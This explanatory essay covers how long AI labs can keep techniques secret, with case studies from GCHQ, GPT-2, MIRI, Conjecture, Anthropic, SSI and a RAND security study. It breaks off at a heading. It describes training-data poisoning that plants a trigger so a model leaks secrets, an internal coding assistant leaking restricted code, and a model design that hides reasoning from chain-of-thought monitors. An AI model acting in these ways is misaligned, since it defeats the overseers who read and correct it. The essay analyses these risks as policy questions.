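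GCHQ and IBM could do little to stop outsiders from rediscovering their techniques, because they had no control over those researchers and could not warn them off a topic without drawing attention to it. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to an engineering society, suggesting that publishing cryptography might break American arms-export rules, but Hellman still presented his group's work at a conference that autumn.

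### Two proofs on one day

Rival AI labs now reach some of the same mathematical results at nearly the same time. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed in the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

The conjecture concerns two ways to reduce a square table of numbers to a single number. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2. The permanent uses a plus sign instead, so it is 4 + 6 = 10. For a 20 × 20 table, both formulas have about 2.4 quintillion terms. The minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

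More exactly, he conjectured that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n × n table in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of n, such as n³ or n¹⁰. Both labs proved this by showing that the power must keep growing as n does. It grows at least in proportion to the cube root of log n in Anthropic's proof, and to the fourth root in OpenAI's. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, outlines the proof by Anthropic's model, which splits the problem into two cases and finishes one of them with diagonalization, an old technique for building something that differs from every item on a list.

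The two proofs were probably independent, meaning that neither lab's model had the other's proof to work from. OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, 17 days before either release, according to WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026). OpenAI's result is also slightly weaker than Anthropic's, and OpenAI would have had little reason to copy a proof and publish a worse version. 张 reports that the proofs differ in some key steps.

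Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought from a first reading that the two labs’ techniques looked similar, with a kind of compression followed by diagonalization. There may be few ways to prove the result, or the models may have learned from the same published mathematics. A rumour about the approach could also have passed between the labs, though there is no evidence of one. The date of 6 November comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders cannot tell which lab was first without a date for Anthropic’s discovery.

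The four-hour gap is therefore a poor measure of lead time. If OpenAI's date is right, it had the result for more than two weeks before releasing it within hours of Anthropic's announcement. It may still have been checking the proof, or it may have released the result because a competitor had. Even so, the conjecture had been open for 47 years, and two labs solved it, probably within weeks or months.

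According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both labs had announced a month earlier, on the same day, 26 October, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old assumption about how long any program must take to solve certain logic problems. But both companies had spoken to the journal *Science* about their results, so they may have agreed on the date.

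Near-simultaneous announcements can also look like a coincidence when the groups have been in contact. In September, OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted an account of his own progress with Levent Alpöge and of his interactions with OpenAI.

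Researchers can also rediscover each other's results because they use the same model. Hall describes a case from July 2026 in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*. An MIT doctoral student and a pair of cryptographers from the University of California gave the same problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. They used the model in different ways, and both obtained a proof without needing anything from each other. A lab that finds a technique with the help of a commercial model has to assume that other customers could find it by asking a similar question.

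These examples are theorems, which suit AI models well because a computer can check a proof. Testing training methods requires expensive experiments, so AI may speed up their rediscovery less.

### The dispute of December 2026

The labs' models also found results that the labs chose not to publish. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) mentions that by late November people outside the labs were speculating that AI companies had cryptographic discoveries too dangerous to release. On 2 December the US government confirmed that American companies had reported discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use.

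The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two US government statements that did not quite agree. Three federal bodies jointly said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA, in a statement of its own, called the discoveries "a significant threat".

The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, added that Google had reported similar progress, though to a lesser extent. The labs had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing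 power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the labs had paused.

Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found" the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They did not mention a pause. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

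Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, had made this argument a day earlier. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies. It opposed slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or "a handful of AI laboratories". Goldwasser and the labs that quoted her may have an interest in this position, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and the labs want to continue their research.

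The labs' account supports her view. If two companies found the weaknesses separately within months, a third with a similar model could do the same, and neither company can keep the secret just by staying quiet. The history supports her less clearly, since IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis from the public for 16 years.

A short delay could still be valuable because each month before an attacker finds the weaknesses gives people more time to switch to newer encryption. Both companies plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, and the rest of the internet will probably take longer. The extra time is a good reason to withhold the methods but a weaker reason to pause the research, because a lab that stops looking won't learn what else an adversary might find.

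In the 1970s, IBM strengthened DES before anyone used it and didn't explain why, so the government could keep the existence of a weakness secret. This time the weaknesses are in systems that people already use, so officials had to ask them to switch, which revealed to every foreign intelligence agency that there was something to find. The labs narrowed the search further by saying that the new "post-quantum" standards are safe. Those standards replace older public-key systems, including RSA and Diffie-Hellman, so the weaknesses probably affect at least one of these older systems, although the labs named none.

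### How far the comparison goes

The two historical cases are a biased sample. Historians can measure how long a secret lasted only if somebody rediscovered it or its owners released it. If GCHQ found something in 1975 that it never declassified and nobody outside has found since, it isn't in the table. The typical well-kept secret may therefore last much longer than three or even sixteen years.

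On the other hand, the table may overstate how long a lead lasted, because it counts the years until somebody published. Another country's intelligence agency might have found the same idea earlier and kept it secret, and GCHQ would then have believed that it was still ahead. AI labs can make the same mistake now that they publish less, because a rival that finds their method may use it without publishing.

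GCHQ also had two protections against leaks that leading AI labs lack. Its staff could go to prison for talking, and no competitors were offering them millions of dollars to leave. Several leading AI labs are also working on the same problems at once. But rediscovering a method for training the largest models may take thousands of chips, while Diffie and Hellman needed little more than time to think.

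## Organisations that withheld methods for safety reasons

GCHQ and IBM kept their discoveries secret to protect national security. Some AI organisations have also withheld work because they feared that others would misuse it or that it would speed up a race to build dangerous systems. OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to do this in 2019 with GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3.

### GPT-2's staged release

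OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, with between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In February 2019 it published a paper on the method but released the weights of only the smallest version. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abusive posts. Over the next nine months it released the rest in order of size, while outsiders built models of their own:

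| 2019 | What OpenAI released | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI described Grover, a similar model that writes fake news |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced a copy of the largest GPT-2 but decided not to release it |
| August | 774 million | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released their own copy of the largest version |
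| September | | The software company Salesforce released CTRL, with 1.6 billion parameters |
| November | 1.5 billion | |

OpenAI withheld its training text, but Gokaslan and Cohen assembled a substitute the same way OpenAI had, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Wired reported that they used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided free. Working from OpenAI's paper, the two students needed about six months. Other researchers persuaded Leahy not to publish his copy, but another appeared two months later.

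*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2. During that time, OpenAI gave four universities and institutes early access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell selected the most readable news stories GPT-2 had written and asked people to judge their credibility. People found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two largest versions scored about 75%, close to real New York Times articles. These two versions also differed little when the stories were not selected for readability, so the final release in November probably added little risk beyond the one in August.

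OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. When machine-written text is rare, most of the posts such a detector flags can still be by people. If 100 of 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of them but also flags 495 posts by people.

OpenAI's staff watched public forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of it, which they attributed to press coverage of GPT-2, but no clear cases. They could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The delay gave OpenAI evidence about the risks before it released the largest model, but nobody can tell whether it prevented any harm. OpenAI also had to choose its release dates without knowing how long its lead would last, because it could find out little about other groups' progress in copying the model.

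A leak can also end a staged release early. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Gokaslan and Cohen released their copy of GPT-2 partly to show that withholding the model was futile. Other critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish. These critics argued that attackers would get the knowledge anyway and that defenders needed it. Grover's developers, for example, thought a model that wrote fake news would help people detect it.

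Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) gave the main theoretical reply in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that how much attackers gain from a publication depends on whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the work but not to discover it themselves.

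Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to flood a shopping site with fake reviews. Ten could develop a suitable model alone and 60 could build one from a paper, so publishing the paper helps 50 people. If 600 could run a finished model, releasing the weights helps 590. OpenAI similarly concluded that GPT-2's staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills.

For defenders, it also matters whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix: in 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often hard to remedy too, because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had already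 imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Some weaknesses in AI systems do resemble software flaws. For example, Google and OpenAI had restricted their APIs by the time Carlini's team published a method for copying a model's last layer. They could do this on their own servers without anyone else having to act. Publication then favoured the defenders, as the theory predicts.

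Detectors offered only limited protection against machine-written text. Grover's developers found that when they filtered its articles through their detector, those that passed were harder to detect afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe's most debatable advice is that researchers who say somebody else will soon publish the same thing should ignore this and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise, every lab can use the others as an excuse. But if only one lab follows this advice, it delays publication only until another lab publishes. Salesforce released CTRL at once, and Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, argued that the dangers of such models were a reason for more openness.

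The theory also deals mainly with deliberate misuse and works less well for rival labs. Under the theory, these labs should gain little from a publication, because they often have the skill to discover the method themselves. But OpenAI's release of o1 seems to have helped its rivals a great deal, perhaps because they had not looked for the method, even if they were able to find it.

### MIRI's undisclosed research

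The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studied how people could keep control of AI smarter than themselves, feared this wider kind of harm. In November 2018 it made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", so new results would stay inside MIRI unless it decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to fears about publishing AI research.

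MIRI's executive director explained the policy in Soares (2018), *2018 Update*. MIRI was trying to develop clearer basic concepts for thinking about AI, and it could not predict what else people might do with them. Soares compared two older ideas:

- **Interval arithmetic** keeps track of how wrong a calculation could be. If one number is between 2 and 3 and another is between 4 and 5, their product is between 8 and 15. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like this, it should share them as widely as possible.
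- **Probability theory** can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it when they developed the machine learning that can. Results of this kind might help people build more powerful AI long before anyone could control it.

Soares thought it could take years to find out whether a result was safe to share. Some of MIRI's researchers were avoiding whole lines of thought because these might lead to dangerous ideas. They reported that they could think more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. MIRI's nondisclosure policy let them develop an idea first and decide later whether to share it.

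He expected the drawbacks to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. The longer it kept a result secret, the more likely somebody else was to find it independently.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main secret project had "largely failed". MIRI had been looking for a new foundation for AI that could replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly. Some of the staff left. By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities, including a campaign for an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI.

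The policy stopped most of MIRI's work from spreading through papers, code and public talks, but the people who left in 2020 still knew what MIRI had tried. There is no sign that any AI company wanted that knowledge. MIRI's secrets may have been safe mainly because they were of little use to anyone building neural networks, so its experience is weak evidence that a lab could protect something valuable in the same way.

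Critics complained that outsiders could not judge the work. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody really knew what MIRI had tried in some areas or how it had turned out, so researchers with similar ideas could not learn from its failures. Anyone donating from 2018 to 2020 would also have had trouble telling a promising secret project from one that was getting nowhere.

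A reader raised the complaint again in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, asking for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs, with at least the hours worked on any that were too dangerous to describe. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI didn't publish full lists because it wanted to be free to try unusual projects without justifying each one, not because of secrecy. MIRI accepted that some donors would go elsewhere. The employee thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing".

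### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Leahy, the student who had withheld his copy of GPT-2, later helped found EleutherAI, the collective that tried to build an open copy of GPT-3. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, a London AI safety company, and again took a more cautious approach. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out the company's rules on "infohazards", meaning information that could speed up the development of more capable AI.

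| Level | Who may know | Who has to agree to relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Everyone on the project and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as all staff or another safety organisation | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | |

A new project that might conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. Where possible, staff discussed secret work aloud rather than in writing. Most were not supposed to know even how many secret projects there were, but the coordinator, Leahy, knew about all of them. Anyone who leaked on purpose would lose their job, including senior managers.

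Conjecture justified the short lists with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With five people, the chance is about 77%. This assumes that each person's behaviour is independent of the others', but it shows why a company that trusts its staff might still share a secret with only a few of them.

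The policy covered published techniques as well as new ones. Staff were not to reveal that Conjecture was using a published method to train networks faster, or even that it was interested in one. This rule would have withheld information about which of many known ideas were worth pursuing. Muon and o1 both suggest that other labs can benefit from such information.

Conjecture designed its secrecy rules mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other policies. The rules could not stop former employees from remembering what they had worked on, or outsiders from rediscovering it independently. They also gave Leahy a lot of power, because he decided whether a leak was deliberate unless he was the suspect.

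Conjecture also keeps its rules on a standing web page, *Information Hazard Policy*. Outsiders cannot tell how well the rules worked, because the public record would look the same whether Conjecture had kept an important discovery secret or had never made one. The clearest benefit is that other organisations can copy the rules, or agree to follow them before exchanging sensitive work.

### Anthropic's first Claude

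Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that in the summer of 2022 the company had about 50 employees and had just trained a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Anthropic held it back because Amodei was unsure it was safe and worried that releasing it could start a race.

Anthropic withheld Claude, which would have shown rivals that such a product could work, but it published the general method. In April 2022 it published a long paper on using human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant. In December, while Claude was still unreleased, it published "constitutional AI", a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

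OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and started the race that Amodei had hoped to avoid. NDTV quoted Amodei as saying that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful such models were, so Anthropic could decide only whether to be the first to show the public. He called waiting "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

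Anthropic explained its change of course in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), saying it had begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far ahead of what the public could already use. A reader replying to a copy of the statement on an internet forum, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, took this to mean that Claude was still slightly ahead, and worried that releasing it would speed up the AI race.

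Some people who spoke to Anthropic's leaders in its early years understood that the company would keep up with the best models but release only second-best ones. Any such policy had ended by March 2024, when Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the common tests. The company has competed for the lead ever since.

Anthropic's reasoning for releasing Claude in 2023 depended on how much rivals could learn from it. Once ChatGPT was out, they would learn little from a similar model, so the safety benefit of waiting fell while the commercial cost rose. The same reasoning can justify almost any release if a lab believes its competitors are close behind, and labs can badly misjudge how close they are, as OpenAI's staff reportedly did before the release of o1. Anthropic's restraint probably delayed public competition by a few months at most, although if a larger company had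 released Claude in the summer of 2022, it might have had the same effect as ChatGPT.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that it would do nothing else until then. This plan goes much further than Anthropic's delay, because without a product to study, rivals cannot time a model's answers, measure its width, train on its outputs or learn from its popularity that an idea works.

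SSI has no customers to pay for its research. It raised $1 billion within three months of its founding, and investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025. They were relying mostly on the reputation of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, since the company had published almost nothing about its work. MIRI's donors also had little published work to judge, though they gave far smaller sums.

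SSI also made job candidates leave their phones in a container that blocks radio signals before they entered the office, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. Meta tried to buy SSI that year, according to press reports, and then hired its chief executive, Gross. Sutskever replaced him, and Levy became president. There is no public evidence that Gross passed on any of SSI's methods. He was better known as an investor than as a researcher, but a chief executive would normally know which lines of research a company was pursuing and which it had dropped.

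SSI had still released no model by November 2025, but Sutskever was less firm about waiting in an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time to build, and that there was value in letting people see powerful AI at work. He also said he had ideas about why people learn from so few examples, but he would not discuss them, saying that researchers could no longer talk freely about every idea in machine learning.

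The company had therefore kept its promise for about 17 months, longer than Anthropic's delay or OpenAI's, but the promise had become conditional. A company that expects to reach its goal in a few years can ask investors to wait, but if the work takes much longer, it will need more patient investors or something to sell.

### How openness helps safety

Sutskever considered an earlier release because people prepare better for a technology they can see, which is one of the main arguments for openness. GPT-2's release let universities study how to detect machine-written text three years before ChatGPT made detection an everyday problem for teachers.

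Outsiders also find flaws that a developer misses or would rather not mention. Giving selected researchers early access provides some of this benefit without a full release, but they may soften their criticism if the developer can end their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. MIRI and SSI gave outsiders even less access, so their staff had to find most of their own mistakes.

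Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that publishing also lets outsiders see what labs are working on and hold them responsible for it. Governments, for example, cannot ask whether a project is safe if they know nothing about it.

Safety methods spread by the same routes as other AI techniques. If Anthropic had kept constitutional AI to itself, the method might have made Claude safer but could not have helped other developers. Even Soares, who defended MIRI's secrecy, wanted results like interval arithmetic to reach as many AI researchers as possible.

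It is hard to recognise in time which methods to withhold. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly as a safety method, because it let people teach a system goals that they could not write down exactly. Five years later OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The method made the model more polite and less likely to help with crimes, but also useful enough to set off the race between AI labs that Anthropic had been trying to avoid.

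## The cost of keeping an AI technique secret

A lab that withholds a technique also has to stop it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND describe five levels of protection against attackers ranging from lone amateurs to the most capable governments, and they leave each lab to decide which level each of its methods warrants. The lowest levels mostly require what any careful software company does, while the highest might require researchers to live on site.

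### How RAND rated the threats

The RAND team held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten took part remotely, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. The experts judged whether attackers of five strengths could use each method of obtaining a secret, and whether the proposed defences would stop them. The team combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5, then compared the scores for attacks and defences to find levels of defence that were too weak or too strict.

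Most of the participants were security specialists, and RAND lists only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The study is therefore a better guide to how secrets leak than to how much each rule would slow research. The published report describes the ratings in words and doesn't give a score for each route.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 routes of attack. They took 38 from an earlier RAND study on protecting model weights and added six that matter mainly for techniques:

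- former employees, who remember what they worked on
- elicitation, in which someone draws out a secret during a conversation that seems innocent
- watching or listening from outside the building
- cameras or microphones hidden inside it
- shoulder surfing, which means reading a screen in person
- poisoned training data, which teaches a model to copy secrets somewhere less secure when it meets a certain phrase or date

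Five of the six attacks depend on what people see, hear or remember, which may be enough to give away a technique but not a model's weights. Some of these attacks are also easier than they sound. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in 46 companies, in which testers tried to get sensitive information just by looking around the office. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

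The weakest attacker in the study is one person with a few days and $1,000. The experts thought even this person could exploit leaked passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because such attacks rely on the lab's mistakes more than the attacker's skill.

The experts worried most about people. Spies can bribe, blackmail or seduce employees, or train someone to apply for a job at the lab. Employees also give information away by accident in conference talks and at parties. AI researchers are used to discussing their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

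A lab's own AI tools can also leak its secrets. A coding assistant that can search all of the lab's code might suggest part of a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file containing it.

### The theft of OpenAI's messages

In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times reported the theft in July 2024, adding that the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

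If they were right, OpenAI lost information about its methods to an attacker at the weaker end of RAND's scale. The intruder would probably have found less if employees had discussed sensitive work only with the teams that needed to know. Outsiders don't know exactly what the messages contained or whether a rival used them.

### Five levels of protection

Each level includes everything in the levels below it and assumes that the lab also protects its weights.

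| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | What it adds | Effect on daily research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with days and $1,000 | Test models kept off the public internet, software that detects intruders | Very little |
| 2 | A professional hacker with weeks and $10,000 | Encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, sensitive work shared only with relevant teams | Little, though researchers see less of other teams' work |
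| 3 | A criminal group of ten with months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments, no personal devices or USB drives, monitoring for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person approval, travel rules, searches on leaving | Changes how the whole lab works |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people, years and $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work, possibly living on site | Security comes before convenience, even in an emergency |

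Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many AI companies already have the first two levels or should want them. Defence contractors already work under rules like those of level 3.

The biggest change comes at level 4. Researchers would leave their phones outside secure areas, get approval for foreign trips and report personal relationships that someone could use to put pressure on them. They would need clearance to publish papers and blog posts that touched on sensitive work. They could not use another company's cloud-based coding assistant, although a lab could run its own model inside the building. The lab might also set "canary traps" by giving people slightly different versions of a training recipe, so that it could trace a leaked copy to the person who had received it.

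At level 5, the most sensitive work would be open only to people with a national security clearance or an equivalent check. An American lab would have to exclude foreign citizens from that work, and they make up a large part of the field. Even then, the researchers say only that a lab could "plausibly" claim to stop most operations of this kind.

A lab can't move to the top security levels quickly. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years, and some measures probably need a government's help. A lab that waits until it has discovered something dangerous will have to protect it with the security it already has.

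### Compartmentalization

The main principle behind the higher levels is compartmentalization, which means dividing a lab's secrets so that no one person, team or computer system holds them all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an invented lab whose training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

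- With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.
- At level 1, she opens the training team's files herself, as any employee could.
- At level 2, her manager asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary that answers her question.
- At level 3, someone on the training team writes a summary without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel. The software raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged information before.
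- At level 4, two people have to approve the summary. Her copy carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and each team's files have separate encryption keys.
- At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, a security officer checks the answer, and two people carry it over on a portable drive.

At level 1, an attacker who steals any employee's password gets the recipe. At level 3, an attacker who takes over all of the data team's computers gets only a summary and would have to break into the training team separately.

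Chen also loses the chance to look through the recipe and notice a mistake or a better idea, because she only gets an answer to the question she asked. Moonshot's engineers, for example, had to understand both Muon and latent attention to design QK-Clip. If the two had been in separate compartments, the engineers might have taken much longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem at level 5, where staff in the most sensitive compartments may work in only one.

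### A simple model of lead time

How much time a lab gains by closing one route depends on which others stay open. Suppose each route has a constant monthly chance of giving a rival the technique or something equivalent. If the routes are independent and the chances are small, they roughly add up. The expected lead time is then one divided by the total. All the numbers here are invented:

| Route | Chance per month before release | Chance per month after release |
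|---|---|---|
| Job moves | 3% | 3% |
| Talk | 2% | 2% |
| Theft | 1% | 1% |
| Independent rediscovery | 4% | 4% |
| What the product reveals | – | 10% |
| Distillation | – | 5% |
| Total | 10% | 25% |
| Expected lead time | 1 ÷ 0.10 = 10 months | 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 months |

If the lab waits T months before releasing a product, its expected lead is

(1 − e⁻ᵃᵀ)/a + e⁻ᵃᵀ/b

where a is the total rate before release (0.10) and b is the total after it (0.25). The term e⁻ᵃᵀ is the chance that the secret lasts until the release. With a six-month wait, this chance is 55%, and the expected lead is 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7 months.

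The lab can also tighten its security by letting fewer people know the technique. Suppose it cuts the number from 60 to 20. If each person is as likely as any other to leave or talk, the combined rate for job moves and talk falls from 5% to about 1.7%.

| Security measure | Expected lead if released at once | If released after six months | If never released |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 6.7 months | 10.0 months |
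| Stop all theft | 4.2 | 7.1 | 11.1 |
| Cut the people who know from 60 to 20 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Stop all theft, talk and leaks through job moves | 5.3 | 9.5 | 25.0 |

If the lab releases its product at once, stopping all theft adds about five days to its lead. Even perfect internal security adds only 1.3 months, because rivals can still learn from the product. Waiting six months to release the product, with no extra security, adds 2.7 months rather than the full six because a rival may get the technique during the wait.

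Security is worth much more to a lab that doesn't release its techniques, because perfect internal security adds 15 months to its lead. But security also slows the lab's own research. Stopping all theft extends the lead of an unreleased technique from 10 months to 11.1. If the security rules slowed research by 10%, the lab would lose about 1.1 months of work over that period, cancelling the gain.

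The model leaves out several important things:

- The rates aren't really constant. Rediscovery becomes more likely as rivals get more computing power, and one departure may lead to others.
- The routes affect each other. A rumour can persuade a rival to start the experiments that lead to rediscovery, as may have happened before o1.
- A rival needs time to turn what it learns into a working system, and distillation gives it the capability without the method.
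- The model counts the time until the first rival succeeds. For safety, it may matter more when the tenth does, or when somebody publishes the method.
- An average says little about one secret. Even if the lab never releases the product and has a total rate of 10%, it has a 26% chance of losing the technique within three months and a 9% chance of keeping it for over two years.

### Whether labs should lock down

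The experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about the upper levels. Those from intelligence agencies mostly thought that shielded rooms and similar protections were essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the money. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, both sides generally accepted that strict measures were expensive and that stopping strong attackers would require them. They disagreed about whether a company's techniques were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

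Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the leading labs were developing the key methods for human-level AI but protecting them poorly, and that China would get those methods if nothing changed. He wanted strict vetting, isolated facilities and eventually the government's help. He acknowledged that security might slow research by around 10%, which one lab in a race could not easily accept alone. But he thought the United States would be better off if every lab accepted the delay than if it developed methods faster and lost them all.

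He also answered the objection that a secret can't last if it is quick to explain. Trading firms have strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour, yet many firms keep their advantage for years. The comparison is reasonable for a technique that a lab uses only internally, but weaker for a released product, because a trading firm doesn't sell its strategy to the public or let rivals query it. Many trading firms can also enforce non-competes, which California labs cannot.

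Gilad Abiri, a law professor, made nearly the opposite argument in 2025. Abiri criticised governments that weaken safety rules to win an AI race, arguing that the lead they gain doesn't last because advantages spread within months. One example was the gap between the best American and Chinese models on a popular ranking, which had fallen from about 9% to 2% in 13 months.

These figures show that leads were short under the security that labs had at the time, but they don't show that stricter security would fail. Aschenbrenner could cite the same figures as evidence that labs were leaking. A Chinese lab could also have caught up through published research, distillation or its own discoveries, and a lockdown would affect only some of these.

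Helen Toner supports better protection for companies' secrets but argues that companies must not use secrecy to hide information about risks. A lab can often disclose risks without revealing its techniques. For example, it can publish how often a model helped testers plan a cyberattack without saying how it trained the model.

### When the technique is also the risk

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an undisclosed method improved the performance of Astra, a forthcoming OpenAI model, but also meant that the model would reveal less of its reasoning. Reports called the method "recurrent depth", a design in which a model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without putting it into words, so developers who read its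 chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour may miss some of them.

In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that some safety experts saw this as a dangerous step towards models whose reasoning people can't follow. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Within days, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves.

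OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the method from rivals. But outsiders needed to know at least what kind of method it was to judge whether they could still trust a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Telling them would also have shown competitors that such a method was possible and given them a hint about where to look.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

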